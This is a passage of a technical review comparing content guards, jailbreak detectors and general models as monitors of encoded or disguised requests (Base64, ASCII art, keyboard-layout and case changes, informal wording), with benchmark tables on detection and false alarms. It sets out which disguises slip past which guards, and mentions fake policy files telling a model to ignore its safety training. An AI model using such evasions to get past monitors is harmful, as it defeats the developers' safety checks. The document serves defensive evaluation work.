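That study also set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chats, which makes the guards easier to compare. A tester can do the same for encoded text, but a threshold that produces 1% false positives on ordinary chats may produce many more on encoded ones. When Oblakov and colleagues transformed their harmless requests, for example, their guard wrongly flagged 13.9% of them, compared with 1.6% of the unaltered ones.

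Intervals matter because many of these tests use only 100 prompts per set. For *n* harmful and *n* harmless requests, the approximate 95% margin of error on the harm gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √[(h(1 − h) + b(1 − b)) / n]

Here *h* and *b* are the flagging rates on harmful and harmless requests, and *n* is the number of requests in each set. For Qwen2.5 with look-alike characters, *h* is 0.91, *b* is 0.30 and *n* is 100, which gives a margin of 0.11. The measured harm gap is +0.61, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from +0.50 to +0.72. Using 400 requests in each set would halve the margin. Testers should also save the verdict on every request, because comparing two guards request by request can reveal smaller differences than comparing their averages.

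### Is it acceptable to block all encoded text?

Some developers might be happy with a guard that flags everything encoded. Few legitimate users write in look-alike characters, and a guard that can't read a message can't confirm that it is safe. Blocking such messages also protects a main model that can read them. Zhang and colleagues mention this argument in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* but take no position on it. Microsoft comes close to this approach in Prompt Shields, a filter for models on its Foundry platform. The documentation classes requests for encoded output as attacks, such as a user asking to talk only in URL encoding, which web addresses use for special characters.

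The argument is strongest for look-alike characters scattered through English words, which hardly anyone types by accident. It is much weaker for Base64, which programmers come across in ordinary files and messages and may paste into a chatbot to decode. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) therefore pairs each risky use of an encoding with a harmless one, such as decoding a Base64 string that reads "Hello World" or asking why web addresses replace a space with "%20".

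Security staff would lose even more, because their job includes examining suspicious text. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) notes that attackers use Base64 to get past email filters, but that ordinary email also uses it for embedded images and for characters outside the basic English set. Telling malicious uses from ordinary ones often depends on context, which a blanket rule ignores.

Some defences encode text themselves. Microsoft's Spotlighting option converts outside documents to Base64 to mark them as less trustworthy for the main model. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) uses both Base64 and the Caesar cipher for a similar purpose. A guard that blocked all encoded text would reject these prompts if it ran after the conversion.

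Speakers of low-resource languages have the most to lose if guard models label all unfamiliar text as "encoded". Waibl and colleagues list these languages as a form of obfuscation, alongside Base64 and ASCII art. That makes sense in a catalogue of attacks, but a Zulu speaker who writes in Zulu isn't hiding anything. An older version of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested the filter, none of them African, and warns that quality may vary in others. In a 50-sample test of a scanner for AI payment agents, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports false alarms on harmless Hebrew text, code blocks and step-by-step tutorials.

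An overall false-positive rate can hide the harm that blanket refusal does to legitimate users. In an invented example, an application receives 10,000 messages a day. Fifty contain Base64, and 2 of those are harmful. Blocking all Base64 stops both harmful messages and 48 harmless ones. The overall false-positive rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even though the application blocks everyone with an honest reason to send Base64.

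Whether blanket refusal is acceptable depends on the application. A bank's customer service chatbot could probably reject Base64 with few complaints, while a coding assistant could not. But even a developer who wants a blanket rule shouldn't rely on a model's tendency to refuse unfamiliar text. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99 of 100 harmful requests in look-alike characters, but only 59 in the bold alphabet. A separate rule that rejects a named encoding would be more predictable, and the developer could then test the guard on the messages the rule lets through.

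## Ciphers, encodings and ASCII art

Two independent benchmarks, BELLS and BELLS-O, compare commercial and open systems on encoded requests. Researchers from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, worked on both. The results cover jailbreak detectors and general-purpose models well, but provide much less evidence about content guards such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, because neither benchmark tested those on encoded text.

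### BELLS

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduced BELLS with 990 plain prompts, split equally into harmless, borderline and harmful. They rewrote these into more than 5,000 jailbreak versions, most of which wrap the request in a story or a role-play. A "syntactic" group changes only the text itself, for example with Base64, ROT13 or reversed spelling, and makes up 13% of the harmful jailbreaks.

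The tests date from January and February 2025, and newer versions have since replaced most of the systems. Five were specialised products: Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, NVIDIA's NeMo and Meta's Prompt Guard, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2. Six were general-purpose models given a short instruction to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

The table combines the paper's results with syntactic detection rates from CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*. (The paper's own results table has the headings for plain and jailbreak prompts the wrong way round.)

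| System | Plain harmful flagged | All harmful jailbreaks flagged | Syntactic jailbreaks flagged | Plain harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 81.7% | 6.2% |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 98.3% | 18.9% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Prompt Guard caught more than half of all jailbreaks but almost none of the syntactic ones. LLM Guard also failed on simple encodings such as Base64, yet its overall jailbreak detection rate was 79.9%. Syntactic prompts count for only about 19% of the overall rate, so a detector that misses all of them can still score 81%.

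Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that these detectors had learned what known jailbreaks look like rather than what makes a request harmful. LLM Guard's results support this, since it flagged only 0.2% of harmful requests that came without a jailbreak.

GPT-4 had the best overall results, catching about 87% of both plain and jailbreak prompts with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. It may have had a slight advantage because the researchers initially labelled the prompts with GPT-4, though people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones.

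### Why NeMo was the exception

NeMo caught 98.3% of syntactic jailbreaks, more than any other system. Unlike the other specialised products, it sends each message to a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5 in this test, with detailed instructions for judging it. Mariaccia and colleagues therefore treat NeMo's success as more evidence that detection depends on general ability.

But GPT-3.5 probably didn't decode many of these prompts. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it couldn't follow even a harmless Base64 request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model, still caught fewer syntactic jailbreaks than NeMo did.

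NeMo may have reached 98.3% mostly by rejecting anything that looked strange. CeSIA reports that NeMo flagged harmful prompts 68 percentage points more often than harmless ones on plain text, but only 7 points more often on jailbreaks, so it must have been flagging most harmless requests that came in a jailbreak. GPT-4's difference fell less, from 83 points to 54. These figures cover all types of jailbreak, and CeSIA doesn't give separate ones for encoded text.

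The benchmark's headline score doesn't penalise this behaviour:

BELLS score = ¼ × detection rate on jailbreaks + ¼ × detection rate on plain prompts + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

Mariaccia and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate here only from plain harmless prompts. They left out harmless jailbreaks because they consider a harmless question in an attack template ambiguous. On this basis, NeMo scored 0.820, the best of the specialised systems, against 0.926 for GPT-4. LLM Guard scored 0.700 even though it flagged 80% of harmless jailbreaks, about the same percentage as for harmful jailbreaks.

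### BELLS-O

The follow-up benchmark, which Mariaccia co-wrote, counts those false alarms. Waibl and colleagues started with 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests and used the same 13 techniques to disguise both sets. A harmless request keeps its "harmless" label however it is disguised. They applied eight of the techniques to every request, plus one of the other five, which are kinds of role-play and persuasion. That would give 6,480 prompts, but 74 translations failed, leaving 6,406.

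BELLS-O covers 33 systems but tests only 19 of them on jailbreaks. These are 14 generalist supervisors and five dedicated detectors (Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, PIGuard and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2). Waibl and colleagues switched off the generalists' reasoning or set it to the minimum, and asked for a one-digit verdict, so the generalists had little more opportunity than a guard to work out a cipher.

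The table gives the median rates for the techniques that change the form of a request.

| Technique | Generalists: harmful flagged | Generalists: harmless flagged | Detectors: harmful flagged | Detectors: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 91.4% | 2.1% | 54.7% | 43.0% |
| Structural obfuscation | 96.2% | 43.5% | 89.4% | 82.0% |
| Broken-up words | 91.0% | 0.5% | 38.4% | 51.0% |
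| ASCII art | 10.1% | 0.5% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| Low-resource language | 80.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 8.1% |

For most techniques, the typical generalist could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the typical detector could not. Each technique had only 100 harmless prompts or slightly fewer, so an individual system's false-positive rate could be off by as much as 10 percentage points.

Structural obfuscation hides a request inside a data format such as JSON or XML, sometimes in a fake policy file that tells the model to ignore its safety training. Generalists caught nearly all the harmful requests in this form but also flagged many harmless ones. Whether those flags are errors is debatable, since a developer may well want to block a message that tries to switch off safety training, even if the request inside is harmless. GPT-5 mini largely separated the two, flagging 92.9% of the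 harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

Broken-up words contain stray characters or separators, as in "The d4og is asleeqp". PIGuard flagged 39% of harmful requests altered in this way and 51% of harmless ones, and LLM Guard flagged 38.4% of the harmful requests and 59% of the harmless ones. Using either detector to block requests would have stopped a larger share of the harmless ones.

### Results on encodings

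The medians hide large differences between individual systems. The last column gives the harm gap in percentage points.

| Supervisor | Encoded harmful flagged | Encoded harmless flagged | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 0.0% | +93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.4% | 0.0% | +93.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.3% | 0.0% | +91.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 94.4% | 27.0% | +67.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% | 1.0% | +28.0 |
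| Lakera Guard | 75.0% | 58.0% | +17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 81.0% | +16.9 |
| LLM Guard | 54.7% | 43.0% | +11.7 |
| PIGuard | 79.5% | 79.0% | +0.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2, both sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b detected more than 90% of encoded harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, so they almost certainly recovered much of the meaning. PIGuard detected 79.5% of the harmful requests but flagged harmless encoded requests just as often, so its detection rate is not evidence that it could tell the two apart. Prompt Guard 2 flagged no requests of either kind.

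Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms came partly from Anthropic's own safety classifiers, which sometimes stopped an exchange before the model could give a verdict. Waibl and colleagues counted each stop as a "harmful" verdict. Leaving out the stops lowers the model's average false-positive rate over all the jailbreak sets from 14.4% to 3.5%. They don't give a corrected figure for encodings alone, but the stops probably account for much of the 81%.

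Waibl and colleagues publish one combined rate for "encoding", which in this test covers Base64, ROT13, leetspeak, Morse code and Braille. Leetspeak is much easier to read than Base64, so a middling rate could mean that a system caught nearly all of one and none of the other.

GPT-5 mini's low detection rate is hard to explain, especially as the smaller GPT-5 nano caught 93.6%. GPT-5 mini may have decoded the requests incorrectly. When Maddula gave small open models harmful requests in Base64, they often output a made-up harmless question as the decoded text and then answered it. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, produced plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. A supervisor that made the same mistake would label the request harmless. Waibl and colleagues recorded only verdicts, so their results can't confirm this.

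Combining several disguises doesn't necessarily hide a request better. Waibl and colleagues also used BET, a tool that builds jailbreaks from 148 elementary changes, such as an encoding, a fictional setting or some distracting text. The dedicated detectors' median detection rate rose from 58.9% with one change to 78.8% with three or more, but their false-positive rate also rose, from 51.7% to 76.6%. The generalists' detection rate rose only from 85.3% to 88.5%, while their false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 23.2%. Both kinds of system flagged more elaborate prompts more often, whether the request was harmful or harmless. The BET results rest on only ten harmful requests and one harmless sentence, so they may not hold for other subjects.

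### ASCII art

This is the word "dog" in ASCII art:

```
####     ###     ####
#   #   #   #   #
#   #   #   #   #  ##
#   #   #   #   #   #
####     ###     ####
```

A person sees a word drawn in ASCII art at once because the rows line up. A language model receives the rows as a single string, so it has to work out which characters sit above each other. Tokenisation makes this harder, because one token may cover several spaces or several # signs.

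ASCII art had the lowest detection rate of any technique in BELLS-O, with a median of 11.6% across all 19 systems. Seventeen of them caught less than half of the harmful requests. LLM Guard caught all of the harmful requests but also flagged all of the harmless ASCII art, while PIGuard caught 90% of the harmful requests and flagged 88% of the harmless ones.

No system separated harmful from harmless ASCII art well. GPT-5.4 flagged 21.3% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and this harm gap of about 20 points was the largest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast each flagged about 44% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 33% and 24% of the harmless ones, respectively.

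The style of lettering probably matters. Waibl and colleagues drew whole prompts with a standard program. Their printed sample has ordinary letters inside a grid of small boxes, so a model could read them without recognising any large shapes. They also cite an earlier attack that draws only the sensitive words and leaves the rest in plain text. That version may be easier for a main model to follow, but BELLS-O doesn't include it.

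These misses are dangerous only if the main model can read the drawing. Developers also use generalists like those in the test to answer users. If these models missed ASCII art because they couldn't read it, they would probably have trouble answering it too. But a developer may use the same model as both supervisor and main model, with reasoning off for the supervisor to save time and on for the main model. The main model could then piece together letters that the supervisor missed.

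### Newer and larger models

More capable generalist models did not reliably catch more jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models, each pair from the same family, using averages over all their jailbreak sets. The last column gives the detection rates for encodings alone, with the older or smaller model first.

| Newer or larger model | Compared with | Change in detection, all jailbreaks | Change in false positives, all jailbreaks | Encoded harmful flagged |
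|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 points | −11.0 points | 99.5% → 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 | 93.9% → 91.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | −7.0 | −10.5 | 93.6% → 29.0% |
| Ministral 14B | Ministral 3B | −6.3 | −19.6 | 77.7% → 30.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Ministral 14B | 0.0 | −3.6 | 30.2% → 52.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +18.5 | +3.6 | 73.9% → 91.3% |

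In five of the six pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms. In three of those five, it also caught fewer attacks. A lower detection rate can be misleading on encodings. Ministral 3B flagged 77.7% of harmful encoded requests and 66% of harmless ones, while Ministral 14B flagged 30.2% of the harmful requests and 24% of the harmless ones. The larger model flagged much less encoded text of either kind and was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

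The gpt-oss pair is the exception, and part of the difference between the two models comes from the scoring. The 20B model often refused to give a verdict, and Waibl and colleagues left those prompts out. Counting refusals as blocks cuts the 120B model's lead in detection from 18.5 points to 11.1 and nearly removes the difference in false positives.

The newest model in these comparisons, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. Later models may read encodings and ASCII art better, but the pattern within model families gives little reason to expect them to also flag more of what they read.

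### The missing content guards

Waibl and colleagues tested each specialised system only on its main task. They ran content guards on plain harmful and harmless requests, and jailbreak detectors on disguised ones. Lakera Guard, which its developer built for both purposes, was the only specialised system they tested on both.

The largest gap in the evidence is that BELLS-O has no figures for Qwen3Guard 8B or Llama Guard 4 on Base64, ASCII art or any other disguise, so its results for "specialised" systems on encodings can't simply be applied to these two models. On plain requests, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2% of the harmless ones.

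Other tests from 2026 fill only part of the gap:

- **Older content guards.** Zhang and colleagues based their near-zero scores for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful prompts per encoding, so a score of zero means that the true detection rate is probably below 4%.
- **Qwen3Guard.** Oblakov and colleagues gave the 8B version almost the same score on altered text (0.896) as on clean text (0.894), but that one score combines several kinds of alteration and doesn't isolate encodings.
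- **A guard with a decoder.** *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small guard that caught all 100 harmful Base64 prompts in its test, but only after a separate step had decoded them. The result shows that the guard can judge plain text once it has it.

Guards that score well on plain requests can score poorly on unfamiliar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open content guards on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The new prompts used no ciphers, but many presented a harmful request as business or academic work. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's fell by only 6.5 points.

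Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts. That is unlikely to explain all of Qwen3Guard's fall, because in BELLS-O it caught 91.0% of the 300 harmful requests that Waibl and colleagues wrote by hand, compared with 97.9% of those they took from existing datasets. The professional framing in Young's prompts probably mattered more. If a change of framing in plain English can have that effect, a developer shouldn't assume that Qwen3Guard handles Base64 well just because it leads the plain-text ranking.

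A request that the guard misses doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, since small open models often misread Base64. But it isn't safe to assume that models will misread other disguised text. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that obfuscated requests drew harmful replies from all seven models tested, including Phi-4 14B, which resisted most other kinds of attack fairly well. The study's obfuscation category includes ciphers, unusual characters and foreign languages, so the result doesn't show which of them worked.

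### Specialised or general supervisors?

The "bitter lesson" of AI research is that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods designed for one task. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that this lesson applies to detecting misuse. They conclude that none of the five specialised products they tested was good enough for high-stakes use, and they recommend building supervision on strong general-purpose models.

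BELLS-O supports only part of that argument. On plain requests, Waibl and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the best content guards and the best generalists. The original BELLS came before Qwen3Guard and tested only one content guard, Llama Guard 4. That was one of the weaker ones, placing 20th of 24 systems in the later plain-text test.

Dedicated detectors were also better than the generalists at spotting prompt injections. PIGuard caught 92.1% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while the best generalist caught 69.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the generalists, because they were instructed to judge whether a text was harmful, and many injections contain no harmful request. Most of the detectors' lead came from one of the two datasets.

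The generalists were clearly better on disguised requests. Averaged over the jailbreak sets that include harmless prompts, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for generalists. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of 90.5% and flagged 15.9% of the harmless prompts.

Honest users rarely write in jailbreak templates, but their fiction can resemble a role-play attack. The false alarms also show that the detectors react to the form of a message, so they are vulnerable to attacks in any form they weren't trained on.

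The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mariaccia and colleagues also recommend Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are general language models with specialised training. Most content guards are too, though they are much smaller. Settling the dispute for encoded text would require testing current content guards and general language models on the same requests.

Accuracy also depends on the instructions. With a longer prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on plain requests rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to as low as 86.1%. A developer who swaps one generalist model for another can't assume that the old instructions will still work.

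A model that already answers users may also be worth using as a supervisor. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked separately. The mismatch reached 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and exceeded 50% for Mistral Large. Asking the model to classify each request first could stop some of those answers, but would require a second call to the model.

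On the jailbreak and injection sets, the typical generalist took 37 times as long as the typical dedicated detector. GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds per prompt and gpt-oss-120b took 2.46, while LLM Guard took 0.02. At the costs Waibl and colleagues measured, a service with a million messages a day would pay about $1,050 a day for GPT-5.2, $136 for gpt-oss-120b and $13 for LLM Guard.

A fast content guard could check most messages, with only those that look encoded going to a generalist model such as GPT-5.2. If that were one message in 200, GPT-5.2 would cost about $5 a day. The saving depends on a cheap and reliable way to recognise encoded text, and any disguised message that looks ordinary would still go to the content guard alone.

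## Altered spelling, keyboard layout and informal wording

Many ordinary users type in capitals, leave the keyboard on the wrong layout or use slang, but few write in Base64. False alarms therefore matter more here than they do for ciphers.

Oblakov and colleagues made the widest comparison of open guards on such text. They ran the same tests on 35 open guards, including their own HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guard for Russian and English with 0.6 billion parameters, and printed the results for 15 side by side. The 15 include Qwen3Guard 8B and Llama Guard 4, which BELLS-O tested only on plain requests.

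### Eight ways to alter a Russian sentence

Oblakov and colleagues started with 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian. They matched the two sets by subject, for example pairing drugs with pharmacology and fascism with the history of fascism. They then applied eight transformations to both sets.

The table gives HiveTraceGuard-Pro's error rates for each transformation. The transformed versions of "Собака спит" ("The dog is asleep") are only illustrations.

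| Transformation | Example | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `Собака спит` | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Lower case | `собака спит` | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Upper case | `СОБАКА СПИТ` | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random case | `сОбАка СпиТ` | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Inserted symbols | `Соб*ака сп_ит` | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Replaced characters | `Соб@ка сп#т` | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Latin letters | `Sobaka spit` | 13.1% | 8.1% |
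| Wrong keyboard layout | `Cjбfrf cgbn` | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewording | `Пёс дрыхнет` | 10.7% | 30.7% |

Capital letters alone more than tripled the false alarms. The wrong keyboard layout and informal rewording weakened the guard most, each lowering the harm gap from 0.91 to about 0.6. The guard flagged about a quarter of the harmless requests in the wrong layout and missed nearly a third of the harmful ones in informal language. With sets of this size, the margin of error on those two rates is 4 or 5 percentage points.

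HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained on five of the eight transformations. Informal rewording was not one of them, which may explain some of the misses. But lower case was also left out, and it did not measurably worsen the model's performance. Informal rewording probably causes more misses because it replaces whole words, including those that signal harm.

The training data also covered leetspeak, invisible characters and phonetic spelling. The test left those out, so it has no figures for them.

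### Four guards compared

The next table compares HiveTraceGuard-Pro with three better-known guards. The "transformed" columns combine all eight transformations.

| Guard | Plain: harmless flagged | Plain: harmful missed | Plain: F1 | Transformed: harmless flagged | Transformed: harmful missed | Transformed: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3% | 8% | 0.80 | 5% | 15% | 0.89 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 2% | 5% | 0.88 | 13% | 13% | 0.85 |
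| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7% | 38% | 0.49 | 24% | 16% | 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% | 43% | 0.61 | 8% | 38% | 0.72 |

Qwen3Guard 8B performed best on the transformed requests. It missed slightly more harmful requests than HiveTraceGuard-Pro but raised far fewer false alarms, even though the test's designers had built HiveTraceGuard-Pro for this kind of text. The main advantage of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the smaller model, was speed. Its median time per request was 14 milliseconds, compared with 153 for Qwen3Guard 8B.

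Llama Guard 3 missed 43% of the unaltered harmful Russian requests. Much of this is due to the language, because Russian isn't one of the eight that Meta lists for the model.

Llama Guard 4 unexpectedly caught more of the harmful requests after transformation (84%) than it did when the same requests were in plain Russian (62%). Its false-positive rate also rose, from 7% to 24%. It may flag text because it looks unusual, as Llama Guard 3 seemed to do with fullwidth letters.

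However, we can't tell how much of the rise in false alarms comes from the altered text. The plain set also contains 3,784 harmless requests from outside the matched pairs, and these seem to be easier to classify. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of the matched harmless requests in plain text, but only about 1.2% of the others. Its false alarms on the matched requests therefore rose from about 5% to 14%, a smaller jump than the table suggests. Oblakov and colleagues don't give these figures for the other guards.

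### Why F1 rose when the guards did worse

Transformation raised both of Qwen3Guard's error rates, but its F1 also rose, from 0.80 to 0.89, because a larger share of the transformed requests were harmful. That share affects F1 but not the error rates. It was 7.5% in plain text (345 of 4,579 requests) and 43% after transformation (2,756 of 6,355). This change alone would raise the F1 of a guard that flagged every request from 0.14 to 0.60.

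Llama Guard 4's scores show the effect most clearly. F1 can also be written in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

The table shows this formula's result for each combination of error rates and mix. The first F1 is 0.50 instead of the published 0.49 because the counts come from rounded rates.

| Error rates | Mix of requests | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | F1 |
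|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 214 | 131 | 296 | 0.50 |
| Plain | Transformed | 1,709 | 1,047 | 252 | 0.72 |
| Transformed | Plain | 290 | 55 | 1,016 | 0.35 |
| Transformed | Transformed | 2,315 | 441 | 864 | 0.78 |

If Llama Guard 4 had kept its plain-text error rates, the new mix of harmful and harmless requests alone would have raised its F1 from 0.50 to 0.72. The change in its error rates added another 0.06. With the original mix, the same change would have cut its F1 to 0.35. Whether the guard appears to improve or get worse therefore depends on how many harmless requests the test includes.

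The harm gap, which doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless requests, rose only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.60. The transformed harmless requests were probably harder, so Llama Guard 4 may have become somewhat better at separating the two kinds, but it also blocked many more people.

On XSafety, another test set in the same comparison, one guard scored an F1 of 96 out of 100 even though it flagged every harmless item.

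A change of form can also make a guard flag more inputs, both safe and unsafe, while getting worse at telling them apart. *ToolRosetta* (2026) rewrites AI agents' actions in different computer syntax and tests guards on the results. When the actions appeared as shell commands, a specialised guard called TS-Guard caught 6.6 percentage points more of the unsafe ones, but its false-positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%, so its harm gap fell. The general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't change any of its verdicts on the same actions.

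### Training on harmful and harmless examples

A guard can learn to treat strange spelling as a sign of harm if all the transformed text in its training data is labelled "unsafe". To avoid this, Oblakov and colleagues transformed both safe and unsafe examples and kept their original labels, so a harmless question about pharmacology was still labelled safe when written in random capitals. This added 38,729 examples to a training set of about 464,000.

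They applied the same idea to jailbreaks. In one part of the training data, 78 of the 84 role-play templates appeared with both harmful and harmless requests.

Oblakov and colleagues don't report a version of their guard trained on transformed harmful text alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the harmless half helped. Sripad Karne made that comparison for indirect wording in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. He had each of 647 harmful requests written in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. With every guard set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the share of requests flagged changed a lot.

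| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The main model in the test, Gemma 4 31B, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. Indirect wording therefore weakened both the guard and the main model, which ciphers rarely do when the main model is small.

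Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on different sets of examples. The detection rates below are for new indirect requests that Gemma answered.

| Training examples | Indirect harmful caught | Indirect harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

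Training on only the harmful versions made the guard classify indirect wording as unsafe. Adding harmless versions removed nearly all the resulting false alarms but lowered detection by 9 points.

A guard can also learn to treat a style as a sign that a prompt is safe. When Karne took the training set with the original wording and added 1,350 harmless prompts that sound harmful, detection fell to about 4%. Many of those prompts were indirect, so the guard learned that indirect wording was safe. Harmless examples help only if harmful examples use the same style too.

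Even the version trained on both labels became more likely to flag harmless prompts that contain a harmful-sounding word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. It flagged 9% of these prompts, compared with 0.4% for the original guard.

### Fewer misses or fewer false alarms

Training HiveTraceGuard-Pro on both harmful and harmless examples didn't remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. After building the guard, Oblakov and colleagues tried six further rounds of training data and one change to the training objective. Changes that helped the guard catch more transformed harmful requests tended to make it flag more transformed harmless ones, and changes that reduced those false alarms tended to make it miss more harmful requests.

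The same thing had happened when they prepared the release version. They changed how often each transformation appeared in training, and false alarms on text in the wrong keyboard layout fell from 35.8% to 26.2%, but misses on such text roughly doubled, from 6.1% to 12.5%. Overall F1 on transformed requests hardly changed, from 0.849 to 0.852.

A later round aimed at reducing false alarms cut them from 26.2% to 22.2% on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, and from 61% to 20% on a public set of harmless prompts designed to sound harmful. Oblakov and colleagues rejected the change because misses on transformed harmful text rose from 9.7% to 11.6%. Many developers would have accepted it, since harmless messages usually far outnumber harmful ones.

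It isn't clear whether the data or the model's size sets the limit, because every version had 0.6 billion parameters. Results for other guard families suggest that size helps. Qwen3Guard's 0.6B version flagged 12% of harmless transformed requests and missed 21% of harmful ones, compared with 5% and 15% for the 8B version. YuFeng-XGuard also improved on both measures between 0.6B and 8B.

But a large model doesn't always handle odd text well. Oblakov and colleagues considered using a 32B model to label training examples for their 0.6B guard. In a sample of requests, the 32B model flagged 83% of the harmless ones typed in the wrong keyboard layout, while the guard flagged 25%.

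*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guards to give the same score to paraphrases of the same reply. After this training, the guards changed their verdicts between paraphrases much less often, and their accuracy on a standard test rose slightly on average. The paraphrases were ordinary rewordings, so the method may not work on misspelled text.

### A small mismatch between training and test

When someone types Russian with the keyboard set to English, the key for "б" produces a comma. The early training data for HiveTraceGuard-Pro followed this rule, so "собака" became `cj,frf`. The test used a conversion that left "б" and four other letters unchanged, so the same word became `cjбfrf`.

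The guard trained on the first conversion missed 67.5% of harmful requests written in the second. After Oblakov and colleagues made the two conversions match and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. The two guards also differed in other ways, so fixing the mismatch may not account for the whole improvement.

In a separate experiment on an earlier version, removing all the wrong-layout examples from training raised the miss rate from 35.7% to 62.6%. The two experiments used different versions of the guard, but they suggest that training on an almost identical cipher may have helped very little. The guard had learned particular strings of characters and couldn't generalise the keyboard shift to slightly different ones.

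The repair made the training data match the test but also made it less like real typing, because a real keyboard does produce the comma. A program generated all the mistyped requests in the test, so the 12.5% miss rate may not hold for messages that people mistype.

### Limits of the comparison

Oblakov and colleagues wrote the Russian test themselves and used it to decide which versions of their guard to keep. They didn't record how often they consulted it, so HiveTraceGuard-Pro's scores may be too high, an advantage the other guards didn't have.

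Testing on familiar data can be misleading. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 4.3% of the harmless model replies in this development set, but 56.3% of 71 harmless replies from a set that its developers had held back until the end. Those 71 replies continued role-play jailbreaks, so they were unusually difficult, but the gap is still very large. The held-back set contains no harmless requests, so it can't provide the same check on the results for requests.

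Each guard also had only one run. Training HiveTraceGuard-Pro three times with the same recipe gave an average F1 of 0.844 on the transformed requests, with a standard deviation of 0.011, so a difference of 0.01 between two guards means little.

The researchers chose every transformation in advance, but someone who downloads an open guard can keep changing a request until it passes. A determined attacker should therefore achieve higher miss rates than the researchers measured.

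### Dialect and literary style

Random typos are a poor substitute for how people really write. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests this on text filters for image generators by comparing dialects with typos that alter a prompt by a similar amount. The typos had almost no effect, while some dialects changed the filters' results substantially. Indian English made very little difference, however, so unfamiliar grammar doesn't always affect the results.

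These errors can affect particular groups of people. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research from 2019 in which older classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English. This is a reason to test current guards on dialect, but it is not evidence of how they perform.

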